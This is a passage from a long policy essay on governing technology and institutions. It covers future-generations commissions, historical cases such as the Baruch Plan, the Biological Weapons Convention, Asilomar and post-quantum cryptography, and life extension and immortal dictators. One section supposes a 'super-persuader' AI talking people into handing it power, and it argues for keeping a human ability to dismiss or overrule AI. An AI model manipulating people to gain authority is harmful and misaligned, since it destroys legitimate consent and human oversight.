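Frequent renewal votes remove nearly all captured institutions, but also most of the good ones. If an institution guards against extinction, even a brief gap could be fatal, so its founders might let basic inspections continue after a failed vote while emergency powers lapse. The table assumes that a captured institution cannot influence the vote. One that controlled the news or the police could, so the first renewal vote should come early, before an institution can gain such control.

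### Bodies for future generations

People not yet born cannot vote on any renewal, so some governments have appointed officials or committees to speak for them. In its *Longtermist institutional reform report*, the charity Founders Pledge considers such bodies promising because they give politicians a reason to think beyond the next election, and it lists Finland's among recent successes. However, the results in four countries have been mixed.

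Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. The commissioner, a retired judge named Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from public bodies and delay legislation by asking for time to prepare an opinion on a bill. Some members of parliament complained about the cost and the interference. Parliament appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006, and it abolished the commission in 2010.

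Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations, Sándor Fülöp, took office in 2008. He investigated complaints about the environment and could ask courts to review official decisions, which gave him more practical power than most such officials have had. The constitution that Orbán's majority adopted, which took effect in 2012, weakened the post's powers and made its holder a deputy to the general ombudsman.

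A 2015 Act created the post of Welsh commissioner, who can advise public bodies and review their decisions. The bodies must publish a response but do not have to comply. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and in 2019 the Welsh government cancelled it even though a planning inspector had recommended approval. This is the best-known result associated with the Act, but Howe's influence is hard to separate from other causes. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cited the cost and said he would have refused on environmental grounds anyway. In a case about a school closure, a High Court judge regarded the Act's main duty as too general for individuals to enforce.

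Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are all serving politicians. The government submits a report on the long-term future once each parliamentary term, and the committee replies. The committee has made long-range thinking a routine part of Finnish politics, but it cannot block a bill. No one has shown that Finnish policy would have been very different without it.

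The two bodies that could seriously obstruct a government lost their powers within about a decade, while the two advisory ones survived. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and Hungary's change came during a much wider concentration of power. But we would expect this pattern if politicians tolerate a representative of the future as long as it causes them little trouble. Founders Pledge also warns that concern for future generations could become one party's cause and so a target for the other. Such a body probably needs allies who benefit today, although Fülöp's office served people who lived near polluters and still lost its powers.

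### Whether authority may pass to AI

Some people would give authority to AI because human institutions are slow and short-sighted. Others want people to keep the final say. A possible compromise is to let AI complete tasks, such as driving a car, but not govern society.

The line between the two is clear at the extremes, since a self-driving car makes life-and-death decisions without governing anyone. It is less clear in public administration, where governing consists largely of tasks. From 2016, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme automatically compared welfare recipients' average incomes with their benefits and demanded repayment from hundreds of thousands of people. Ministers never gave a computer authority over the welfare system, but by removing most of the human checks, they let its calculations determine who owed money. The method was unlawful, and the government abandoned it in 2019. The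 software was simple. A more capable system would have made fewer mistakes, giving officials less reason to check it.

Political participation gives governments information and makes them consider many people's interests. Bostrom and colleagues take the case for delegation seriously and suggest that a superintelligence might do both better than voters can. Participation would then be valuable only for its own sake and for the legitimacy it gives to decisions. But elections also let people dismiss a ruler who serves them badly, and that becomes more valuable as the ruler becomes more powerful. Nobody can yet verify an AI system's goals well enough to give up the ability to dismiss it.

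A popular vote would not necessarily make a transfer of authority legitimate either. Bostrom and colleagues describe a "super-persuader", an AI system able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. If people agreed to hand over power after hearing from such a system, their agreement would do very little to show that the transfer was legitimate. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might count only if people had equally capable AI advisers of their own. Those advisers would have to be independent of the system that stood to gain power, and a country with only one leading AI company might not have any that were.

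It is safer to make each transfer of authority to AI temporary and let officials cancel it. They could let AI run a power grid or draft regulations for a fixed period while people kept the legal right to overrule it. But the right is of little use if nobody remembers how to do the work. Airlines have pilots practise flying by hand because autopilots sometimes fail. A government that relied on AI would need similar drills, in which officials tried to run essential services without it for a day or a week.

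## Earlier attempts to govern a technology in advance

Much of the case for early institutions rests on argument and invented numbers. Six historical attempts to set rules for a young technology, in nuclear physics, space, biology, medicine and cryptography, provide some evidence to test it against. One attempt produced no agreement, one produced a treaty that a leading signatory secretly broke, and the other four have done fairly well so far.

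### The Baruch Plan for atomic energy, 1946

Some scientists foresaw a nuclear arms race before anyone had a bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and start negotiating international control. That September two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

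*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how such warnings became official policy. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee, whose expert advisers included J. Robert Oppenheimer. By March the committee and its advisers had produced a plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They thought inspectors alone could not stop a determined government, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread the plants among several countries so that no state would hold them all if the system collapsed.

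President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch added swift punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as the first step, with the United States giving up its bombs only later. Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states destroy their bombs first and discuss checks afterwards. The UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none for Baruch's plan on 31 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the plan as dead by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

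Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure to put nuclear weapons under international control "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb. American officials wanted their own bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and many expected the United States to be the only country with one for years. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car.

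Even two willing governments would have struggled with the order of the steps. If the Soviet Union had let in the surveyors first, it would have revealed its secrets before getting anything in return, and the United States could then have withdrawn. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have identified targets for American bombers.

Rivals can insure each other against losing a race only while neither knows who will win, and by 1946 the United States had the bomb. Bohr made his proposal earlier, but even then the United States was far ahead and Soviet spies had infiltrated its bomb project. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have been enough to secure an agreement. They think that would have required radically different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength between the two countries.

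The plan's designers also made two technical mistakes. They believed engineers could "denature" nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs, which is not possible, and they thought uranium was rare enough for one authority to control. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that prospectors had found much more of it by the 1950s. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, therefore inspects nuclear material instead of owning it.

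### The Outer Space Treaty, 1967

Agreement on space was easier because no country yet had much to lose there, but it still took a decade. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* recounts that the United States proposed international inspection of space objects in 1957, before the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite. The Soviet Union refused, and for years it would discuss space only if the talks also covered American missile bases abroad. It dropped that condition after the two countries signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Both submitted draft treaties on the same day in June 1966, and diplomats had settled the text by December.

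The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, building military bases on the Moon, or claiming territory there. It provides for visits to stations on the Moon but not for inspection of satellites. American officials accepted this gap because they thought their tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit.

Nobody has publicly identified a nuclear weapon in orbit since then. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Outer Space Treaty* page lists 116 countries that have ratified the treaty. The Soviet Union got around it in the late 1960s by developing a missile that would enter orbit but come down before completing a full circuit. The American government chose not to call tests of the missile a violation.

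Tracking can locate a satellite but cannot show what is inside it. This limit matters more now that the United States has accused Russia of planning to put a nuclear weapon in orbit. Prensa Latina's *Russia will remain in the Outer Space Treaty* reported in February 2026 that Russia says it does not intend to leave the treaty. The Secure World Foundation's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) reviews possible checks, including inspections at launch sites and spacecraft that approach a suspicious satellite to look for radiation. It concludes that no single method is likely to be enough, and that governments should add checks without reopening the treaty.

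The early treaty settled what few governments wanted to do anyway and left the more valuable questions open. The United States plans to base missile interceptors in space as part of its Golden Dome defence system. Raju (2026) notes in *Space security governance* that this would be the first time any state had openly deployed weapons in orbit, but the treaty allows it as long as the interceptors are not weapons of mass destruction. The treaty also leaves unclear whether a company may own what it mines on the Moon. Diplomats wrote a further agreement in 1979 to share such resources, but the United States, Russia and China have not ratified it.

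### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

In 1969 Britain proposed a worldwide ban on biological weapons, and President Nixon ended the American programme. The British draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspection, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). Governments signed the resulting convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

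The Soviet Union was already breaking the Biological Weapons Convention when it took effect in 1975. At the end of 1971, the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a large expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew to 40 or 50 facilities. Several were factories that together could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat.

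Western governments learned much more in October 1989, when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected. American and British leaders and officials then raised the subject with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times, and Gorbachev denied that the programme existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 and agreed to let foreigners visit the military laboratories. But Russian negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996, and the three main laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

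The Soviet government's reasons are uncertain because its records remain secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) relies mainly on scientists from the programme's civilian branch, who took no part in the highest decisions. According to Zilinskas, Soviet biology had fallen behind, and leading biologists won support for genetic engineering by promising the army better weapons. Soviet generals probably also suspected that the Americans had moved their programme into companies and universities rather than ending it.

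Zilinskas adds that the Soviet programme was even more secret than the nuclear one, because it was about to become illegal. Very few officials knew enough to question it. A ban without inspections may therefore have shielded the programme from scrutiny inside the Soviet government as well as abroad.

Inspections would probably have made cheating on this scale much harder. A small programme can be hidden in a vaccine plant, which uses similar equipment, but dozens of sites would have been difficult to explain. But the Soviet Union might well have refused to sign a treaty that allowed inspections, so the choice in 1972 may have been between this convention and none. The convention did give Western governments a legal basis for their complaints. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) reports that it still has no independent inspection body.

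### The Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, 1975

In the early 1970s, researchers in California learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) describes how scientists responded. Some who heard about the work at a conference in 1973 wrote to the US National Academies that they had no evidence of a hazard but thought it prudent to look for one. In 1974 Paul Berg, whose laboratory had done some of the first experiments, and several colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain kinds of research, and as far as anyone can tell, all of them did.

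About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. In three days they agreed to match the containment of each experiment to its estimated risk, to use bacteria less likely to survive outside the laboratory, and to keep postponing the most dangerous work. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the research it funded. The whole process had taken about three years. Experience suggested that most of the experiments were safe, and the institutes began relaxing the rules in 1978.

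When scientists met at Asilomar in 1975 to set safety rules for recombinant DNA research, it helped that almost nobody was making money from the technique yet. Genentech, the first major company to use it, opened in 1976. The scientists also shared a funder that could withhold grants from anyone who ignored the rules. The AI researchers and others who met at Asilomar in 2017 agreed on 23 principles for beneficial AI but had no comparable way to enforce them.

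The people who would have been exposed to an accident had little say. Sundaram counts a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist among the participants, and notes that some critics suspected the scientists of trying to avoid stricter regulation. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a new laboratory, halted the riskier experiments for several months while a panel of residents reviewed them. The panel let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions.

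Asilomar dealt well with accidents by careful scientists, but its organisers left biological warfare off the agenda, so it did nothing about governments that intended harm. The Soviet Union was already building a secret programme to make pathogens deadlier with the technique under discussion.

### The Warnock report and the 14-day limit, 1984

In 1978 Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England. The technique produced spare embryos that scientists wanted to study, and people disagreed deeply about how those embryos should be treated. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984.

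Warnock's committee recommended that a public authority license all IVF treatment and embryo research, and that nobody keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. The primitive streak, the first sign of the body's axis, appears at about that age, and an embryo rarely splits into twins afterwards. The committee did not try to settle when a person begins. Warnock wanted a number because anyone can count days, whereas scientists and theologians could argue indefinitely about moral status. Even so, three of the sixteen members opposed all research on embryos.

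In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research, but its supporters ran out of parliamentary time. Medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority that year, which gave politicians several years to see how regulation worked. In 1990 the Commons backed the research by 364 to 193, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began work in 1991, nine years after the government appointed the committee. The authority inspects clinics and laboratories and can withdraw their licences. By law, neither its chair nor its deputy chair may be a doctor or an embryo researcher.

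For decades the 14-day limit on embryo research restricted almost nobody, because embryos died in the laboratory well before then. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew them for 12 or 13 days. They stopped because of the rule, which Parliament had persuaded scientists to accept when it had little effect on their work.

Some scientists now want to extend the limit, since research beyond 14 days might explain many miscarriages. In 2021 the main international society of stem cell researchers stopped treating the limit as absolute. The drafters of the 1990 Act also did not foresee that scientists could use stem cells to make structures that closely resemble embryos. Other parts of the law have changed more easily. In 2015, after years of scientific reviews and public consultation, Parliament allowed the authority to license a treatment that uses a donor's mitochondria to prevent inherited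 disease.

### Quantum-resistant cryptography, 2016 to 2026

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve some of the most important of these problems. No such machine existed, but replacing the encryption would take so long that it was unsafe to wait until one was built.

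The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the reasoning into an inequality. If data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and a machine that can break it arrives in *z* years, then some secrets will leak if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

The term *x* is included because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later. If medical records must stay private for 20 years and replacing their encryption takes 10, work has to begin 30 years before the quantum computer arrives.

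In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for new methods that could withstand attacks by future quantum computers. It received 82 designs, and researchers spent years trying to break them. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke one finalist, Rainbow, in a weekend on a laptop. Later that year two Belgian researchers broke another promising candidate, SIKE, in about an hour. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024.

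An open contest suited the problem because nobody had to trust the judgement of NIST or anyone else. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green notes that a complete attack is very easy to check, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with AI, that significantly weakened HAWK, a newer candidate that no working system relied on. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because organisations were already choosing replacements.

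In December 2026 the standards became urgent for a reason their designers had not planned for. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so exploiting them does not require a quantum computer. They do not affect NIST's new standards, which rely on different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The US government had already called for a faster move to those standards on 2 December, and eight large technology companies supported that call in the *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026).

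Standards made for one threat were therefore ready when AI produced another, but by only 28 months. If NIST had started three years later and worked at the same speed, it would have published in August 2027, which would have been too late. The outcome was also partly luck, because a different discovery might have broken the mathematics behind the new standards rather than the old ones.

Not everyone adopted the standards as soon as they were ready. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to them several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Hospitals and small companies with old equipment will probably take much longer. The new encryption also cannot protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

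A sudden failure of encryption could expose bank accounts and state secrets and let criminals forge software updates, but it is not an existential risk, because people would survive and could replace the broken methods. The case is therefore good evidence about lead time but much weaker evidence about dangers that allow no second attempt.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Lead time | Verification | Number of actors | Commercial stakes | Outcome |
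|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | A year of talks, with no institution at the end | International ownership and inspection, never agreed | Two that mattered | Unclear at the time | Failed, and an arms race followed |
| Outer Space Treaty | 10 years from first proposal to treaty | None for satellites, but states could track them | Two that mattered | Very low in 1967 | No known nuclear weapon in orbit |
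| Biological Weapons Convention | About 6 years | None | Two main negotiators, but many states able to cheat | Low for weapons | One major power cheated for two decades |
| Asilomar | About 3 years | Funders and local committees | A small research community | Almost none | Scientists complied, and funders later relaxed the rules |
| Warnock | 9 years | Licences and inspections | One country's clinics and laboratories | Modest | The limit has held |
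| Quantum-resistant cryptography | 8 years to the first standards | Anyone could try to break a design | One standards body, but a vast number of users | High, but most companies wanted secure systems | Ready in time, not yet fully adopted |

These lead times are worrying for anyone who expects a fast transition. The quickest success took three years, and it involved only a few hundred scientists who knew one another and mostly agreed. The two treaties that governments signed took six and ten years. The space treaty took ten, though drafting it took only about six months. Most of the decade was spent waiting for the superpowers to want an agreement, so having a draft ready could save only part of the delay.

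Formal verification matters less than whether other states can see a violation. Neither the Outer Space Treaty, which banned nuclear weapons from orbit, nor the Biological Weapons Convention provided for inspections of the weapons it banned. Other states can see rockets from far away but not fermenters in a closed laboratory, which may explain why states kept the first treaty and the Soviet Union broke the second. But their motives also differed. Nuclear missiles on the ground were cheaper and more dependable than bombs in orbit, whereas Soviet generals and biologists both stood to gain from the biological weapons programme.

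Low commercial stakes seem to have helped at Asilomar, and low military stakes helped in space. NIST succeeded in cryptography even though companies had a great deal of money at risk, but a bank that adopts better encryption protects itself even if its competitors do not. A developer who pauses a dangerous project may lose the market to somebody else, so NIST's success is a better model for defensive measures than for restraint.

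### Controls that cost more than they save

Civil nuclear power may have been regulated too strictly. Critics argue that strict regulation made reactors so expensive that countries burned coal instead.

The deaths from a lost or delayed reactor are easy to estimate roughly. In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that coal power in Europe causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, nearly all from air pollution, and that nuclear power causes less than 0.1. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If coal plants supply that electricity instead, about 200 more people die each year, so delaying 20 such reactors by one year would cause about 4,000 deaths, the same as the number of cancer deaths projected from Chernobyl. The coal figure could be four times too high or too low, and gas kills far fewer people than coal.

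Closing reactors can be harmful too. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down its reactors, electricity prices rose, and people heated their homes less in winter. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, estimates that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident itself.

It is harder to say how much of the blame belongs to regulation. American reactors became much more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s, when regulators changed requirements during construction and builders had to redo finished work. But demand for electricity also grew more slowly after 1973, and interest rates rose. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that "soft" costs such as supervising workers accounted for more than half the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment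 buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Critics can reply that strict rules create much of the need for supervision. South Korea, which kept building similar designs, reduced its costs while regulating safety.

Part of the dispute is over the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable". Supporters consider it sensible caution because nobody has shown that very small doses are harmless. Critics say it gives regulators no point at which to stop adding requirements, because when power gets cheaper, operators have more money they could reasonably spend on safety. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the principle and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

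Regulators have an incentive to be too cautious here, because reporters and politicians will blame them for an accident, while nobody can name the people who died because a reactor was never built. But looser rules might have led to another serious accident, after which voters might have closed many more plants. Comparing the coal deaths with actual accident deaths leaves out this possibility, so it probably overstates the case against regulation.

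### What historical analogy can support

Six cases are too few to show which features make an institution succeed. Even if lead time, verification, number of actors and commercial stakes were each rated only high or low, there would be 16 possible combinations. Several features also occur together. The Asilomar scientists, for example, were few, had little money at stake and shared a funder, so nobody can tell which of these mattered most.

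Famous cases are also a biased sample. If 20 of 100 attempts to govern a technology early succeed, and historians write about half the successes but only a tenth of the failures, readers will find ten successes and eight failures and conclude that such attempts usually work. The bias could also favor failures, because an arms race attracts more historians than a technical standard that prevented a problem.

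The hardest question to answer is what would have happened without each institution. Recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than some biologists feared, so there might have been no disaster even without Asilomar. States might have kept nuclear weapons out of orbit without a treaty. And if Britain had set no limit on embryo research, a public backlash might have led to a complete ban, or scientists might have learned more about miscarriage.

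A single case can disprove a sweeping claim, but it can't show how often the exception occurs. The 14-day limit shows that a rule written before scientists can break it need not be obsolete by the time they can. The Soviet programme shows that a great power may sign a ban while planning to violate it. NIST's standards show that preparation can be useful even when a different threat arrives from the one expected.

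Cases are also useful for studying how people make decisions. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation, whose outcome might have changed with one large shock. They therefore focus less on the plan's failure than on what officials believed, what they kept secret and why their support faded. Such evidence can reveal problems that negotiators over another technology should expect, such as deciding the order of disarmament.

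The lessons of the Baruch Plan apply less well where AI differs from nuclear technology. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology, and that outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than dangerous work on AI. A country also gains little from more warheads once it can survive an attack and retaliate, but AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful. These differences make AI harder to control, but today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1946, which favours agreement. The plan's failure is therefore not a reliable guide to the odds of the proposed AI treaties, though it suggests that their drafters should settle who has to give up what, and in what order, before they argue about punishments.

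## Designing institutions for radical life extension

Britain limited embryo research decades before anyone could have broken the limit. Legislators have a similar chance to act early on radical life extension, because its political dangers would build up slowly. They have to decide whether to go further and hold back the medicine until their institutions are ready for it.

### Ageing research in 2026

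Biologists can already slow ageing in laboratory animals. In the 1990s Cynthia Kenyon showed that changing a few genes made nematode worms live much longer, and other researchers have since lengthened the lives of mice. Nothing comparable works in people. In *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Sandberg described one hopeful sign: diabetics who took the drug metformin seemed to outlive healthy people of the same age. A Danish study in 2022 did not find that advantage.

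The most ambitious human trial so far tries to make old cells young again. The Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that return an adult cell to an embryo-like state. A full return could cause tumours, so the Boston company Life Biosciences aims for a partial one, using three of the genes and leaving out the one most closely linked to cancer. American regulators cleared its trial in January 2026, and *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reported the first treatment in June. By October, three people with glaucoma, an eye disease, had received the treatment. It appeared safe, and two of them showed early signs of better vision (Park, 2026, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*). An independent safety board has since allowed the company to triple the dose (凤凰网, 2026, *全球首个细胞“返老还童”人体试验取得阶段性成功*). Three patients are too few to show that the treatment works,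 and success in the eye would not show that it can extend life.

### How long people would live without ageing

An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. Ending ageing would hold that risk at a young adult's level, which in the United States is about one in 1,000 each year. At that constant risk, the chance of surviving *t* years is 0.999<sup>*t*</sup>, which falls to one half after about 690 years. Roughly 37 per cent of people would reach 1,000, and one in ten would reach 2,300. People would still die in accidents, epidemics and murders, so "immortality" is a misleading word for an end to ageing.

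### The case for reforming institutions first

In *Against immortality?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022), the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt accepts that almost every death is a tragedy for the person who dies. His worry is about society. He imagines a button that would have stopped people ageing 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 years ago, and finds that he does not want to press it. His argument has three steps:

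1. Death removes rulers and ideas that might otherwise stay for ever. Many repressive dictators die of natural causes, and younger people replace those who will not change their minds.
2. Without death from ageing, a dictator would have been much more likely to conquer the world and keep it permanently.
3. Ideally, therefore, humanity would wait for immortality until society was mature enough to handle it.

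Cotton-Barratt holds the conclusion tentatively. He would gladly raise life expectancy by 10 or 50 per cent, and hesitates only over something like a hundredfold increase. He says his objection is to the way enthusiasts talk about defeating death, and that research on ageing may deserve more attention than it gets.

### What happens when dictators die

If the first step is right, a dictator's death should often bring change. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, found that it seldom does. They studied all 79 authoritarian leaders who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012, and summarised the results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*

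| | After a natural death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the same year | 6% | 32% |
| Share of fallen regimes that gave way to democracy | 30% | 46% |

*Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, an earlier article by the same two political scientists, gives a higher figure. It reports that the regime persisted in 92 per cent of cases when a ruler died in office, while other exits brought it down about half the time. The two political scientists did not explain why the figures differ. The earlier article covers 1946 to 2014 but also counts 79 deaths, and it does not say how long a regime had to last to count as persisting. The difference between 92 and 87 per cent of 79 is about four regimes, which perhaps survived the succession itself but fell within the year. On either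 figure, the regime survives the ruler's death about nine times in ten.

The usual explanation is that a dictator who dies of natural causes in office leaves behind people who never tried to remove him. They owe their privileges to the regime, so they quickly agree on a successor. When President Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, power passed smoothly to his prime minister, although the constitution named somebody else. Regimes built around one man are more fragile. About 22 per cent of them collapsed when he died, compared with 6 per cent of regimes backed by a strong party or army.

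Comparing deaths with coups understates the importance of death, because plotters stage coups to change who rules. For life extension, the relevant comparison is with the same dictator staying alive. Nobody can observe that, but the published percentages give a hint. About 13 per cent of regimes fell within a year of the dictator's death, whereas only about 3 per cent of the surviving regimes fell in each of the next four years. Death does seem to create a limited opportunity for regime change, but the estimate is rough because it rests on only about ten collapses in the first year.

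Small risks at each succession also add up over centuries. If a regime has an 87 per cent chance of surviving each succession and its rulers die every twenty years, it has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a century of successions and a 12 per cent chance of surviving three centuries of them. A regime whose ruler never aged would avoid these successions.

A regime can also survive while its policies improve. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) reports that repression tends to ease in the five years after an authoritarian leader leaves, especially one who had ruled for at least twenty years. The Communist Party kept power after Stalin died, but it released millions of prisoners from the camps. In Uzbekistan, Karimov's successor freed some political prisoners and ended systematic forced labour in the cotton harvest. This does not always happen. Bashar al-Assad began his rule in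 Syria with modest reforms, but his father's old associates blocked them.

### The average dictator and the rare extreme

Sandberg built a statistical model of how a ruler's risk of losing power changes with age, then removed the effect of ageing to estimate how much it matters. Authoritarian rulers stay in power for about 12 years on average, and in the model they stay only four years longer if they do not age. Relatively few die of natural causes, and more often their own associates get tired of waiting and overthrow them.

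The rulers who matter most for lock-in differ from the average. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that among authoritarian leaders since the Cold War who had held power for twenty years or more, death in office was the most common exit, at 31 per cent. The share was 40 per cent for those who had also concentrated power in their own hands, and 50 per cent for those who were also at least 65. Coups removed only a tenth of the twenty-year rulers. Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He attributes the rise mainly to better medicine and better methods of keeping power.

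The economist Bryan Caplan thought there was an 80 per cent chance that an immortal Stalin would still have been ruling Russia in 2018. Sandberg disagreed. Caplan's estimate implies that Stalin's risk of losing power would have stayed at about 0.34 per cent a year for 65 years. If Stalin had faced the same yearly risk as rulers who last 12 years on average, his chance of staying in power that long would have been less than 0.5 per cent. He had already ruled for 26 years when he died, so his risk was probably well below average, but nobody can say how far below.

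Cotton-Barratt found Sandberg's results only somewhat reassuring, because he was worried about extreme cases. He doubted that the data would show it if 2 per cent of dictators could work out how to hold a country for a thousand years. He is right about the data, since every dictator so far has aged. His 2 per cent is a guess, but it shows how rare cases could accumulate. In 2016 there were 55 dictatorships. If each gets a new ruler every 12 years, about 460 people will become dictators in a century, and 2 per cent of them is about nine. Ageing now removes such people within a few decades. Without ageing, most of the nine would still be in power at the end of the century, and more would join them in the next.

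Another reader answered that gifted and public-spirited people would live longer too, and that they far outnumber dictators. Cotton-Barratt replied that a dictator would use violence against exactly those people.

An ageless dictator might be better for the economy than one who ages. *No Country for Old Men* models a dictator who spreads a country's resources over the time he expects to rule, and predicts slower growth as that time runs out. Data from 116 countries support the prediction. But a prosperous dictatorship can be as permanent as a poor one, and prosperity might help the dictator stay in power.

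The first step of the argument therefore holds in a weaker form. Death is the most common way for the most entrenched rulers to lose power, although a ruler's death seldom brings down the regime.

### Scientific change after a funeral

Sandberg expects life extension to cause more trouble in universities than in dictatorships. A professor who never aged would keep getting better at academic politics and might hold a post indefinitely. This could slow science if the physicist Max Planck was right that new ideas gain acceptance as their opponents die.

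"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8 per cent more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and his colleagues found few cases in which the dead scientist had controlled grants or journals. Outsiders seem mostly to have stayed away by choice while a famous person dominated the subject. Term limits for department heads and journal editors would therefore reproduce only part of the effect.

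The study measures the effect of losing a leader, not the effect of age. Some resistance to new ideas comes from ageing brains, and a treatment might reduce it. Robert Wiblin mentioned British research in which people's political views settled in middle age and then became more changeable after retirement, apparently not because of mental decline. This may be because retirees no longer have a career to defend. If so, a long-lived society might stay more open-minded if people changed careers every few decades.

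### The cost of waiting

Sandberg puts deaths from age-related conditions at about 100,000 a day. At that rate, more than 7 billion people would die during a 200-year wait for better institutions. One of Cotton-Barratt's readers thought such a wait would be a mistake if it lowered the risk of permanent totalitarianism only from 0.4 to 0.39 per cent. Those percentages are invented, and whether any delay is justified depends on how much it lowers the risk and whether future people count.

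*Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators*, from the advocacy site Lifespan.io, uses a story to argue that it would be wrong to withhold life extension so that dictators die. Everyone in the world has a slow disease that is always fatal, and one country has an evil dictator. The article asks whether we would refuse to develop a cure so that he would eventually die. Few people would if he threatened only one country, but the story is less persuasive if he might take over the world and never give up power.

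Waiting also has a practical weakness, because dictators have no reason to use the extra time to limit their own power. They could even continue the research themselves; Stalin had a life-extension programme.

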